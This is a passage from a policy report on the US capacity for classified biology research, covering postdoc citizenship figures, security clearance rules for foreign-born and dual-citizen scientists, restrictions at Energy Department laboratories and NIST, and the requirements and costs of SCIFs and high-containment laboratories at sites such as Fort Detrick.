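A center can employ so many people who are ineligible for clearances because it also does a lot of unclassified research, which a postdoc can work on for years without entering a secure area. The figures combine all the centers, so the 110 biologists on visas may work mostly at ones that do little or no classified research. Still, the overall share suggests that the centers' managers, who understand clearance rules better than almost any university does, have not found enough citizens for their postdoc positions, or have preferred to hire the strongest applicants regardless of nationality.

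The total of 237 matters as much as the visa share to anyone planning classified biology. The centers had 127 biology postdocs who were citizens or permanent residents, spread across the country and every branch of the subject. Universities had more than 60 times as many. A program that wanted many young biologists would therefore have to recruit from universities, where the visa share is higher and few people have had any contact with secret work.

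### Is a small cleared core enough?

More than half of the people with STEM doctorates in American defense-related industries are foreign-born, according to a 2022 finding by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Jauregui-Volpe cites the finding in *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering*, an article for the Association of American Universities. Advocates of easier immigration for scientists often use such figures to argue that national security depends on foreign talent.

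The finding supports that argument over the long run, since many of these people must have come as students or young researchers. It is weaker evidence about clearances, because some of the foreign-born doctorate holders will be naturalized citizens with clearances, and others may work on unclassified products for companies in a defense-related industry. The finding therefore doesn't show that secret programs depend on non-citizens or have found a way around the rule.

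A defender of the rule could also argue that a secret program needs only a small cleared core. Other scientists, including foreigners, would keep publishing openly, and a few dozen cleared specialists would read the literature and apply it to the secret problem. The totals support this, since about 23,150 employed US citizens hold American doctorates in microbiology or immunology, and a program that wanted 50 of them would need roughly one in 460. The core could even come from existing groups. If 38 percent of postdocs are citizens, as estimated, and they are distributed among groups at random, 91 percent of five-postdoc groups would include at least one citizen and 63 percent would include at least two.

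The reply is less convincing for narrow specialties. In 2024 American universities awarded 91 doctorates in virology, 23 of them to temporary visa holders. The other 68 went to citizens and permanent residents, and all the country's employers, including hospitals, drug companies and universities, were recruiting from that group. Some virologists take their degrees in general microbiology, so the real supply is larger, but only a handful of people may have worked with a particular family of viruses. If the best of them is on a temporary visa, few of the 23,150 citizens elsewhere in the field could take that person's place.

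A small core of cleared scientists is also better suited to judging results than to producing them. Two of them can read an intelligence report and decide whether its claims are plausible, but running a large set of experiments takes many people, and in biology most of those people are postdocs and students. The scientists who could fill the core also have little to do with defense now. Of the 10,842 biology postdocs with federal support in 2024, NIH paid for 8,230 (76 percent), the Defense Department for 316 and the Energy Department for 162, according to NCSES's *Detailed primary source of federal support for postdoctoral appointees*.

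There are probably enough eligible American biologists for a modest classified program that can choose its people well in advance. There are much less likely to be enough for a program that needs a rare specialty at short notice, or one that needs a whole working laboratory.

### What has changed since 2024

The most recent full counts of postdocs are from 2024, before the changes in visa policy and research funding of 2025 and 2026. NCSES reported a record 69,877 postdocs in all surveyed fields that year, with 58.3 percent on temporary visas. Biology had 20,234, which was 3.7 percent more than the year before but still fewer than in 2020. Since the overall visa share barely changed, the share in biology was probably still close to 58 percent.

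International enrollment in science and engineering fell 9 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to *NSB Report on U.S. Science and Engineering Released Amid Dismissals* (Cobb, 2026). The main reason was a 24 percent fall in master's students from India, which matters less for biology laboratories than a fall in doctoral students or postdocs would. The policies of 2025 can't fully explain the fall in master's students, because it began earlier. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of new full-time master's students on temporary visas fell 21 percent, while the number of new full-time doctoral students on such visas rose 2 percent.

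The best evidence from laboratories themselves is a survey of 1,000 NIH-funded researchers, which STAT News covered in May 2026 and ITIF, a technology policy think tank, summarized. Thirteen percent said their laboratories had lost researchers to other countries because of changes in NIH funding, and 14 percent said immigration policies had forced scientists, students or postdocs to turn down offers. Laboratories also reported fewer applications from abroad. Because a laboratory that lost one person counts the same as one that lost five, these percentages can't be converted into a number of missing scientists. They do suggest that the effect is real, but that most laboratories had not yet lost researchers or had offers turned down for these reasons. Biology is more exposed than its visa share alone would suggest, because NIH pays for about 41 percent of all biology postdocs, foreign and American.

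If foreign researchers keep leaving, workforce statistics will look better for classified work even though no more people will be able to do it. If a tenth of the biology postdocs on visas in 2023 had gone home and not been replaced, the visa share would have fallen from 58.5 to about 56 percent, with no change in the number of citizens. More Americans might eventually take the vacant positions, but only if those positions were still funded.

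A lasting fall in arrivals would reduce the number of naturalized scientists many years from now, which could shrink the number who are eligible. Jauregui-Volpe notes that 32,650 (73 percent) of the 44,450 temporary visa holders who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023. Some of them will become citizens, as 48,450 of today's employed life science doctorate holders already have. Naturalized citizens make up almost a quarter of the life scientists in that survey who meet the citizenship requirement.

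## Can a scientist with foreign citizenship or foreign ties be cleared?

A scientist who is not a US citizen cannot get a security clearance, no matter how long she has lived in the US or what clearance she holds in her own country. At most, she can get a limited access authorization, which covers particular information for a single project. Citizens with foreign relatives, foreign funding or a second passport can get clearances, but adjudicators examine each of those ties, and having close family in China can be enough for a refusal.

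The citizenship rule comes from *Executive Order 12968*, which President Clinton signed in August 1995. The order requires agencies to resolve any doubt about a person in favor of national security. It also forbids discrimination by national origin, so a virologist born in Wuhan who became a US citizen last year is legally as eligible as one born in Ohio. The contractor rule in the eCFR requires employers to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that might require access to classified information.

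### The exception for foreign experts

An agency can grant a non-citizen a limited access authorization when a particular classified contract urgently requires that person's unusual expertise and no citizen who has or could get a clearance is readily available. That last condition is easiest to meet in a narrow specialty, where the few experts may all be foreign.

The scientist must apply for the authorization through her employer. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the employer must first get either a written decision that the government may disclose the information to her or an export license from the State Department. The official responsible for the program endorses the application, and the employer submits a plan for controlling her access to technology. She then undergoes the investigation used for Top Secret clearances, although the authorization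 covers information only up to Secret. Unlike a citizen, she cannot have temporary access while she waits.

Under the 1995 order, investigators must also be able to examine the previous ten years of the scientist's life. That could be impossible if she spent most of them in a country that does not cooperate with American investigators. An agency head or senior security official can make exceptions to the order's conditions, but only to further substantial national security interests.

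The authorization never covers Top Secret material, nuclear weapons data, communications security or intelligence. It also excludes anything the United States has not approved for release to the scientist's country. Information from NATO or another government has its own restrictions.

The bar on access to intelligence probably matters most in biology. If the Secret report in the earlier example of Dr. Hale's virology group came from intelligence, her foreign doctoral student could not read it under a limited access authorization, even if he had discovered the mutation himself. An authorization would be more useful for classified research that the US government did itself, such as testing a vaccine against an engineered strain, as long as officials were willing to share the results with his country.

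The authorization ends with the project, and its holder commits a security breach if she sees classified information outside its scope. Her colleagues also cannot leave her alone in the secure room, because a Defense Department checklist on STIG Viewer (2026) requires a cleared US citizen to keep the classified material under continuous control and supervision.

DCSA's instructions don't include a count of these authorizations, and there seems to be no recent public total. The regulation reserves them for "rare circumstances", and the amount of paperwork probably helps keep them rare.

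### Citizens with relatives, grants and passports abroad

If the applicant is a citizen, adjudicators apply the 13 guidelines in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), a directive usually called SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence issued it as Security Executive Agent, the head of clearance policy. Three of the guidelines concern foreign ties. Each lists facts that may disqualify an applicant and facts that may offset them, and adjudicators weigh both along with everything else they know about the person.

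Guideline A, on allegiance, covers conduct such as espionage, sabotage and terrorism, and sympathy with people who commit them, but it does not list foreign birth.

Guideline B, on foreign influence, affects many more biologists. A relative, friend or professional associate abroad is a concern if the contact creates a "heightened risk" that someone could exploit or pressure the applicant. Adjudicators should consider which country is involved and whether it is known to target Americans to obtain secrets. A co-author at a Chinese military university is likely to cause trouble for an applicant, while one at Oxford who emails just as often is not.

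Parents in China are a harder security concern to resolve than a co-author, because an applicant can't end the relationship as she could a collaboration. She can argue that her parents' positions and activities make it unlikely that she would have to choose between them and the United States, or that her ties to the United States are so deep that she would choose it. In its published appeal decisions, the Defense Department puts a heavy burden of persuasion on applicants with close relatives in hostile countries.

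Some applicants meet this kind of burden. In a hearing decision, the Department of Defense (2017) granted eligibility to an applicant with ties to Afghanistan, although that case concerned sensitive rather than classified information. It is unknown how often scientists with parents in China succeed, because published decisions leave out applicants' names and nobody appears to have collected the ones about biologists.

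A foreign grant is not a listed concern in itself. Adjudicators would want to know who paid, whether the money is still coming, and what the scientist owes in return. A finished fellowship from a European charity creates little conflict of interest, but a current salary from a Chinese state university could create a serious one, because the scientist might want to help her employer with information she has a duty to protect.

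A more serious problem is membership in a talent program, through which a government, most famously China's, recruits scientists abroad, often with salaries and laboratories. Joining one may amount to working for a foreign government, which is a listed concern under Guideline C, on foreign preference. Hiding it is worse, because deliberate omissions fall under a separate guideline on personal conduct. Turab Lookman, a physicist at Los Alamos, falsely told a counterintelligence officer that China's Thousand Talents program had not recruited him. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to making a false statement and received five years' probation and a $75,000 fine.

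A second passport is now less of an obstacle to a clearance. Under the 2005 guidelines, a US citizen could be disqualified for exercising the rights of a foreign citizenship. ClearanceJobs' *New dual citizenship guideline security clearance eligibility* (2017) called the end of that policy the only major change in SEAD 4, which replaced the 2005 guidelines. Dual citizenship, or using its privileges, no longer disqualifies applicants unless it conflicts with US interests or they try to conceal it. Applicants must still report the foreign passport and use their US passport to enter or leave the United States.

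### Four scientists

A Canadian immunologist who has had a green card for six years and works at a university in Seattle cannot get a clearance. She might conceivably get a limited access authorization for a Secret project that involves no intelligence information, but her university would have to show that no suitable American was available, and there are many American immunologists. Her best course is to become a citizen, which permanent residents can usually do after five years. She could then apply for a clearance in the ordinary way, and having parents in Toronto would be unlikely to disqualify her.

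A computational biologist who came from China as a student and became a US citizen in 2019 is eligible to apply for a clearance, but the outcome is uncertain. She has an American husband, two children and a house in Maryland, and she calls her parents, retired teachers in Chengdu, every Sunday. Adjudicators can disregard contact that is casual and infrequent, but weekly calls to one's parents are neither, so her case depends on her parents' ordinary careers and her own life in Maryland. It would be much weaker if her father had worked for a military research institute. If her parents lived in Portugal, the same calls would probably cause little difficulty.

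A microbiologist at Porton Down, the British defense laboratory, holds Developed Vetting, a high-level British clearance. If the British government sends her to the United States as its representative, the two governments can confirm her clearance, and American officials can show her what they have agreed to release to Britain. If she resigns and joins an American company, she becomes an ordinary foreign employee. The company may attach her British certificate to an application for a limited access authorization, but the certificate doesn't replace the authorization. The company could also employ her on a NATO contract and give her NATO information for that contract only, once DCSA had verified her clearance with the British government.

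Britain gives more weight to residence than the United States does. Applicants normally need to have lived in the country for five years to get a Security Check, the usual clearance for secret material, and for ten years to get Developed Vetting. The government reserves some posts for British nationals, and vetting officers still look at foreign ties. But a French postdoc who has lived in London for six years may well be able to get a British clearance, while the same time in Boston would not make them eligible for an American one.

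A Chinese postdoc on a temporary visa at a California university could not, in practice, be cleared, even if he were the leading expert on a coronavirus protein. A limited access authorization would require American officials to treat the information as releasable to China, which is hard to imagine for Secret biodefense work. An agency head could in theory make an exception. Without one, he could continue his unclassified research and a cleared colleague could read his papers, but she could not tell him which classified question they help answer.

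### Energy Department laboratories and NIST

The postdoc's citizenship also limits where he can do unclassified research. Since April 15, 2025, federal law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas of the national security laboratories, which include Los Alamos and Livermore (Ambrose 2024, *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*). The statute, as published on CustomsMobile, also covers nuclear weapons plants and sites that support naval reactors. Los Alamos withdrew physical and computer access that it had already approved, according to its *Communication to the LANSCE User Community*, a notice to researchers who use its neutron source.

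The ban exempts permanent residents, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes statutes. A Chinese citizen with a green card may therefore be able to do unclassified research at Los Alamos but cannot get a clearance. The Energy Secretary can waive the ban for others by giving Congress 30 days' notice and certifying, among other things, that the visit serves national security and will involve no classified information.

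At the Department of Energy's other laboratories, foreign scientists need approval under the department's March 31 order, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026). An approval lasts up to four years for most people, but up to two for citizens of countries listed as sensitive and for anyone who works on a sensitive subject or in a more restricted area. The department can renew approvals, so a scientist may stay longer. Citizens of "countries of risk", a group that includes China, need an under secretary's approval to work on certain restricted technologies.

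That extra review does not apply to research at many of the department's user facilities, which outside scientists can book for experiments. A Chinese structural biologist, for example, can still apply to use the X-ray source at Argonne National Laboratory without an under secretary's approval. The order also exempts Americans with a second citizenship.

Congress may go further. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2026 contained new restrictions on citizens of the same four countries at Energy Department facilities. A separate proposal, the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (GATE Act), would extend the ban to all the national laboratories. Kredo (2026) reported in *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* that a House version would add Cuba to the list and require the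 Energy Department and the FBI to approve any exception. It was still a bill in August.

The position at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is less clear. NIST is mainly a center for measurement science, but it also houses CAISI, which tests advanced AI models. In February, Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) reported a plan to limit foreign graduate students and postdocs to three years there. A science doctorate takes five to seven years, so a source at NIST said the limit amounted to a ban on graduate students from any foreign country.

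*NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026), in Physics Today, cites NIST scientists who said that the limit was retroactive and included green-card holders. They said reviews would start in March with people from six "high-risk" countries, including China, and finish by the end of the year with Australians, Canadians, New Zealanders and Britons. The scientists had seen nothing in writing, and on February 24 senior managers told them that decisions were not final. In its first public statement, NIST defended the policy as a way to safeguard American science, Boulder Reporting Lab reported. On March 5 a senator questioned the nominee for NIST director about the reports, according to Stephenson (2026). It is unclear whether NIST has since applied the limit as first described.

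The House Science Committee Democrats objected to the reported NIST policy in *Science Democrats Concerned Over Reports of Problematic NIST Policy for Foreign Researchers* (2026), describing it as a limit on "foreign-born researchers". That term includes naturalized citizens, whom the reported policy does not cover.

### Does the citizenship rule keep out spies?

A clearance depends on investigating someone's past, and American investigators can do little in Beijing or Tehran. Foreign governments can also threaten relatives who live under their control. A foreign citizen may also owe legal duties to another state. *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (IANS, 2026) reports that Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee made this argument about China's National Intelligence Law, which they said requires Chinese citizens to help the intelligence services on request. A foreign citizen who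 steals secrets can go home, where American courts may not be able to reach him.

The case of Klaus Fuchs shows the risk of relying on an ally's vetting when admitting foreign scientists. Fuchs, a German-born physicist, became a British subject in 1942. Britain vetted him and sent him to join the American atomic bomb project, and he gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

Some statistics also support scrutinizing foreign ties. In a 2008 study for the Defense Department, Katherine Herbig found that 35 percent of Americans who began spying after 1990 were naturalized citizens, far above their share of the population. But the number of spies was small, and most were American by birth. The study also covered only Americans, so it cannot show whether non-citizens with clearances would have spied more often, and hardly any non-citizens have had the access needed to test this.

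Requiring citizenship does not protect against an attack by a citizen inside the defense program, which is what the FBI concluded happened in 2001. It attributed that year's anthrax letters, the worst biological attack in recent American history, to Bruce Ivins, an American-born microbiologist at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

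The case for keeping foreigners out of unclassified laboratories is weaker because those laboratories hold no secrets. Supporters answer that unclassified research can still have military uses. Congress heard at a 2025 hearing, covered by MeriTalk, that Chinese nationals had taken information from Energy Department laboratories to build advanced military technology, and a former department official called for a wider ban. Cotton and Lee cite department data showing about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs. These figures show the extent of access but don't measure theft. When Congress first considered the ban at the weapons laboratories, the Biden administration objected that the department already screened visitors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024).

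Critics of the rules worry about bias as well as lost talent. Henderson (2019) points out that the foreign influence guideline affects naturalized citizens and the children of immigrants most. An adjudicator can apply it without prejudice and still refuse Chinese Americans more often, because they are more likely to have family in China.

Criminal cases have made the suspicion worse. In 1999 prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American at Los Alamos, with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologized to him. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which prosecutors also charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions. One of them, the MIT engineer Gang Chen, spent a year under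 indictment before prosecutors dropped the case. MIT Technology Review counted 148 people charged under the initiative by late 2021, about 88 percent of them of Chinese heritage.

The department ended the initiative in 2022. The official who reviewed it said it had created a harmful perception of bias, but that he had found no sign that prejudice drove the prosecutions. The 88 percent figure cannot settle whether it did, because a campaign against Chinese espionage would charge many people with ties to China even if every case were sound. The collapse of cases like Chen's is better evidence that prosecutors had treated paperwork problems as a sign of more serious wrongdoing.

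None of these were decisions about clearances, but they probably affect who applies. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. The respondents were not a random sample, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. Still, a scientist who is afraid to apply for an ordinary grant is unlikely to apply for a clearance, which requires answering questions about every close foreign contact.

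Officials are divided about foreign talent. In an August 2026 strategy, the White House promised to attract and retain leading foreign scientists in fields critical to national security, as Graham (2026) reported in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*. The previous year's National Security Strategy had described global talent as undercutting American workers. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that private AI laboratories should vet foreign researchers by individual risk instead of excluding them.

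The evidence supports that approach better than a uniform rule for all non-citizens. The arguments about investigation and coercion are strong for a recent arrival from China but weak for a Canadian who has lived in Seattle for a decade. Investigators could check the Canadian almost as easily as her American neighbors. Neither can get a clearance under the present rule, while the biologist with parents in Chengdu can at least have her case decided on its facts.

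## Where can classified biological work be done?

Much classified biological work consists of reading, modeling and judging evidence, which a cleared biologist can do in a secure office with an approved computer. The United States has thousands of such offices. It is much harder to find a place for a classified experiment on a dangerous pathogen, because the room must meet separate standards for protecting information and containing microbes. Only a few American sites are publicly known to handle both secrets and dangerous pathogens, and the two largest are next to each other at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

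### What a secure room must have

Intelligence Community Directive 705 and its technical specifications set the standard for SCIFs. The walls must run from the true floor to the true ceiling, so that nobody can climb over them above a false ceiling. They must also muffle sound enough that a listener outside can't understand even loud speech. Any duct or vent larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a sheet of office paper, ordinarily needs bars so that nobody can crawl through. The room needs an intrusion alarm and guards who will respond to it. People must leave phones, smartwatches and other personal devices outside, and can keep classified files only on computers and networks that the government has approved for them.

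Electronic equipment also gives off stray radio emissions that an eavesdropper may be able to read. The precautions against this are called TEMPEST. Newer standards call for stronger shielding, such as foils that block radio signals in both directions, according to Bisnow's real estate article *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges*. The shielding is expensive to add to an existing room, and some SCIFs now in use may fail their next review without it.

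These features can also keep out authorized employees with disabilities. GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2024) examined these physical barriers in SCIFs and found that agencies had taken some steps to remove them, such as adding automatic door openers.

Secret papers that don't come from intelligence need only an approved safe, not a SCIF. Laboratory samples are harder to store, because a −80°C freezer is not an approved safe. If the sample itself would reveal something classified, the government may have to approve the whole room for storage.

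### The price of a SCIF

The accounting and consulting firm Plante Moran, in *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), puts the cost of a large SCIF at around $500 per square foot and says small or complex ones often exceed $1,000. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000. These rough figures come from companies and magazines that serve the building trade, and no government audit seems to have checked them. At $1,000 per square foot, a 1,000-square-foot suite with desks for five or six biologists and a small meeting room would cost about $1 million.

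Labor accounts for some of the cost. All construction workers must be US citizens, Plante Moran says, and some need clearances, which limits the choice of contractors. Under the Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), planners start with the local cost per square foot of an ordinary administrative building, then add one set of factors for the extra construction and another for security labor. Because the method starts from an office building, it is a poor guide to the cost of a secure room with biosafety cabinets and animal cages.

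*Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) and Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)* (Cofer and Rau, 2022) lists four phases of a SCIF project: planning, design, construction and accreditation. There seems to be no published average for how long a whole project takes. An organization pays for the first three phases before it knows whether the facility will be accredited.

Foerschler, an engineer writing for the Society of American Military Engineers, says that thousands of SCIFs exist in government buildings, military bases, embassies and contractors' offices. Their exact number and locations are classified, according to Bisnow, so a biologist may work near a suitable room without knowing it. Some SCIFs are portable and can be as small as a shipping container. A few support manufacturing or hardware assembly instead of desk work, so a secure laboratory bench is unusual but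 compatible with the system.

### What a high-containment laboratory must have

Biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as plague bacteria. Researchers enter through two sets of self-closing doors and handle the microbes inside ventilated cabinets. Fans draw air inward from cleaner areas so a leak doesn't drift into the corridor. BSL-4 is for the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus. Its staff usually wear full-body suits with their own air supply and take a chemical shower in the suit on the way out. Exhaust air passes through fine filters, and the lab must sterilize waste water before it reaches a sewer.

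The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department must also approve and inspect any laboratory that holds select agents.

The approvals can take longer than construction. The Department of Homeland Security's National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) at Fort Detrick was completed in 2009. Its BSL-3 laboratories opened in December 2012, after CDC and the Agriculture Department had accredited them, according to Tradeline's *NBACC Opens BSL-3 Labs* (2012). Boston University completed its National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories in 2008 but did not start BSL-4 work there until 2018, after lawsuits and repeated safety reviews. That laboratory does open research, so the ten-year delay was not due to secrecy.

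Containment is also expensive. *Proliferation of Laboratories Handling Biological Weapons Agents* (Hammond, 2007) lists sizes and budgets for dozens of laboratories. Hammond headed the Sunshine Project, a group that opposed the expansion of biodefense research, but he took most of the figures from government documents. NBACC was estimated at $141 million for 160,000 square feet, or about $880 per square foot averaged over laboratories and offices. Estimates from that period can be far too low. Hammond listed a planned federal animal disease laboratory at $451 million, and the government eventually spent about $1.25 billion to build it in Manhattan, Kansas.

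Running costs continue for as long as the laboratory stays open. In November, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, awarded Boston University's laboratories $57.5 million over five years, an average of $11.5 million a year (Boston University, 2026).

The country doesn't lack containment space in total. Hammond counted about 14,000 square feet of working BSL-4 space in 2004 and more than 165,000 built, under construction or planned by 2007. If all of that had been built, NBACC's 11,000 square feet of BSL-4 space would be about 7 percent of the total. Most of the rest belongs to universities and health or agriculture agencies that built it for open research.

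### Where containment and secrecy conflict

Security officers and biosafety officers both want few doors, sealed gaps in the walls, a record of everyone who enters and a background check on each of them. Their requirements conflict over ventilation. A containment laboratory needs large ducts to keep air flowing inward, but in a SCIF every duct that crosses the outer wall is a possible route for sound or an intruder. Engineers can fit bars and sound baffles, but these obstruct the airflow, so engineers have to account for them when designing the fans and filters. Adding bars and baffles later would mean rebalancing and retesting the whole ventilation system.

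The rules are clearer for emergencies. SCIF standards let emergency crews enter whatever their clearance status, with an escort where practical, so rescuers don't have to wait for a clearance check if a researcher collapses in a BSL-4 suit. Security officers debrief the crews afterward if they saw anything classified. Containment makes it harder to get people out quickly, because they may be contaminated. A laboratory that does classified work needs a plan for closing files and locking screens while somebody is still in the chemical shower, and must rehearse it with the local fire department.

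Records are a less obvious problem. Anything that leaves a BSL-4 laboratory must be sterilized, which would ruin most notebooks, so scientists usually send their data out electronically. The federal biosafety manual calls for a communication link between the laboratory and the outside. If the data are classified, that link must belong to an approved network, and a researcher can't substitute a tablet or an ordinary intercom. A classified hard drive that fails inside the laboratory must be decontaminated and then securely destroyed.

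Modern instruments make it harder to work in a secure room. DNA sequencers and microscopes often connect to the internet so that the manufacturer can update the software or diagnose a fault. In a secure room, staff have to disable those connections and any built-in radios, and bring in updates by an approved route. If a machine breaks, a drive that has held secrets can't go back to the factory. The manufacturer's engineer may be a foreign citizen, or an American without a clearance, so someone has to cover or remove the classified material and escort the engineer. The same applies to the people who change air filters and test the cabinets, and they come on a regular schedule. A laboratory can train cleared staff to do the maintenance, but it then pays for specialists whom an open laboratory would hire for a few days a year.

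Secrecy and safety conflict most sharply over outside inspections, because safety depends on inspectors seeing everything. The select agent rules let inspectors arrive without notice. A secret laboratory has to admit them and still protect its information, so in practice either some inspectors need clearances or staff must be able to hide classified material quickly. Hiding it could defeat the purpose of the inspection if the inspector needs to know which strain is in the freezer.

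The best argument for admitting inspectors comes from the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick. In the summer of 2019, the CDC, a civilian health agency, stopped pathogen research there after finding lapses in safety procedures (Williams, *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab’s Disease Research*). The laboratory resumed some work that autumn but did not get permission to resume fully until March 2020, according to Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020). If secrecy had kept the inspectors out, the lapses might have continued.

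Neighbors and local officials have even less access than inspectors. Institutions that take NIH money for genetic engineering have local biosafety committees, whose minutes the public can request, but the minutes for a classified project could hardly include the organism's name. In *Germs, Viruses, and Secrets*, Pearson (2007) told Congress that such committees should review all high-risk pathogen research, classified or not, and that every BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratory should have to hold a federal license. He was especially concerned about threat assessment, which examines possible weapons for defensive purposes and is typically classified.

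This kind of oversight was weak even in open laboratories. Hammond's group compared committee minutes with federal grant records at 100 institutions that had laboratories at BSL-3 or higher. It could match every relevant grant to a review at only two of them, and 73 percent of the committees did not routinely name the pathogens. Missing minutes don't prove that a review never happened, and the survey is almost twenty years old. Still, secrecy would remove a check that may already have been working poorly.

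### Sites with both secrets and pathogens

The table lists the best-documented federal sites. Public records show which sites have both classified programs and containment laboratories, but they rarely show whether classified information is allowed in a particular containment room, because agencies don't disclose where their SCIFs are.

| Site and owner | Size | Cost | Staff | Latest known status | Source for size and cost |
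|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBACC, Fort Detrick (Homeland Security) | 160,000 sq ft, with 30,000 at BSL-3 and 11,000 at BSL-4 | $141 million (2007 estimate) | More than 150 in 2020 | All laboratories open since December 2012 | Tradeline; Hammond |
| USAMRIID, Fort Detrick (Army) | 8,640 sq ft at BSL-4 in the building of 1969; 27,531 planned for its replacement | Part of a $1.2 billion campus plan | 900 planned for the replacement's first phase | Full research resumed in March 2020 | Hammond |
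| Lawrence Livermore (Energy) | 1,500 sq ft, with three BSL-3 rooms | $1.5 million (2002 plan) | No public figure | Opened in 2008 | Hammond |
| Los Alamos (Energy) | 3,000 sq ft, with 800 at BSL-3 | No public figure | No public figure | Not yet in use in 2007, because of a lawsuit | Hammond |

NBACC is the clearest case, because the government built it for sensitive biodefense work after the 2001 anthrax letters. A contractor, the Battelle National Biodefense Institute, runs it. One of its two centers analyzes biological evidence for criminal investigations and the other studies biological threats, according to DHS's *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center*. NBACC shows that a building can provide both containment and secrecy when designers plan for both from the start. It also shows how much the country depends on a few sites. The Trump administration proposed closing NBACC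 in its 2018 budget, and it survived because Congress kept funding it.

USAMRIID is older and larger, and publishes much of its research. The Army also has BSL-3 laboratories at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and at Edgewood in Maryland, on bases that host other classified work. These are the most likely alternatives for a project that can't go to Fort Detrick, but neither is known to have a BSL-4 laboratory.

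### The shutdown at the Integrated Research Facility

A third BSL-4 building at Fort Detrick, NIH's Integrated Research Facility, is an open-science laboratory and is not known to host secret experiments. It is relevant here because it is one of about a dozen BSL-4 laboratories in North America and belongs to the same campus partnership of eight federal agencies. NIAID's *Strategic Plan 2024–2027* describes its specialty as imaging, which lets researchers follow a disease inside an infected animal without leaving containment. Hammond put its size at about 148,000 square feet, with roughly 20,000 at BSL-4, and its construction budget at $105 million.

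The Department of Health and Human Services stopped research at the facility, which had 168 staff, on April 29, 2025. *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations* (Schemmel, 2025) reports that an official confirmed the pause and that an unnamed source described repeated safety incidents. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. later testified that a contractor might have been exposed to Ebola and that the FBI was investigating. Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.-Led HHS Has Shut Down Federal Lab* included a warning that idle equipment would cost more to bring back into use.

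The formal pause has apparently ended, but it is unclear how much work has resumed. Maryland Senators Chris Van Hollen and Angela Alsobrooks and Representative April McClain Delaney wrote to Kennedy and the NIH director on March 18 to ask when officials had lifted the pause, what had happened to the staff and when the facility would be fully operational (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2026). NIAID had meanwhile moved the facility to a different division. In June, NIH (2026) listed someone from the facility among the guests at a biosafety committee meeting, which is weak evidence that the facility was at least planning experiments.

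Its future also depends on its parent institute's priorities. NIAID told staff to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its web pages, and planned to de-emphasize both subjects, according to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. NIAID still pays for containment laboratories, as the November award to Boston University shows, but funding an open university laboratory doesn't create a place for secret experiments.

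Counting the 2019 order at USAMRIID, safety concerns have halted work in two of Fort Detrick's three BSL-4 buildings within six years. Moving a classified project to a neighboring laboratory during such a halt would be difficult, because that laboratory would need free space, staff cleared for the project, and permission to hold both the pathogen and the classified information.

### Biology at the nuclear weapons laboratories

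Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have cleared scientists, guarded sites and some of the world's most powerful computers, so they seem well suited to classified biology. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to advise it, said the laboratories had unique capabilities. But in *Additional Considerations* (2025) it judged their biology programs "incidental and inadequately empowered" to face new biological weapons. It urged Congress to give more authority and money to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that oversees the three laboratories.

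The commission did not say how much money the programs had or needed, and its job was to make the case for biotechnology. But the size of the laboratories supports its judgment. Livermore's three BSL-3 rooms were to occupy 1,500 square feet, while NBACC has 30,000 square feet of BSL-3 space.

The commission singled out for praise Livermore's GUIDE (Generative Unconstrained Intelligent Drug Engineering) program, which relies heavily on computing and uses models to help design medical countermeasures. Strengthening the weapons laboratories would therefore probably help most with classified modeling, and would do less for experiments on live pathogens unless Congress also paid for more containment space.

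### Desk work and bench work

Suppose Dr. Hale and her postdoc, both now with the right approvals, return to the intelligence report about a vaccine-resistant virus. They first need to judge whether the claim makes sense, which they can do in any SCIF they are allowed to enter, with the report, published papers and a computer. They then need to model how the mutation changes the shape of a viral protein. This is still desk work, but the approved computer needs the right software and enough processing power. Reading what an AI model has written about a pathogen is also desk work.

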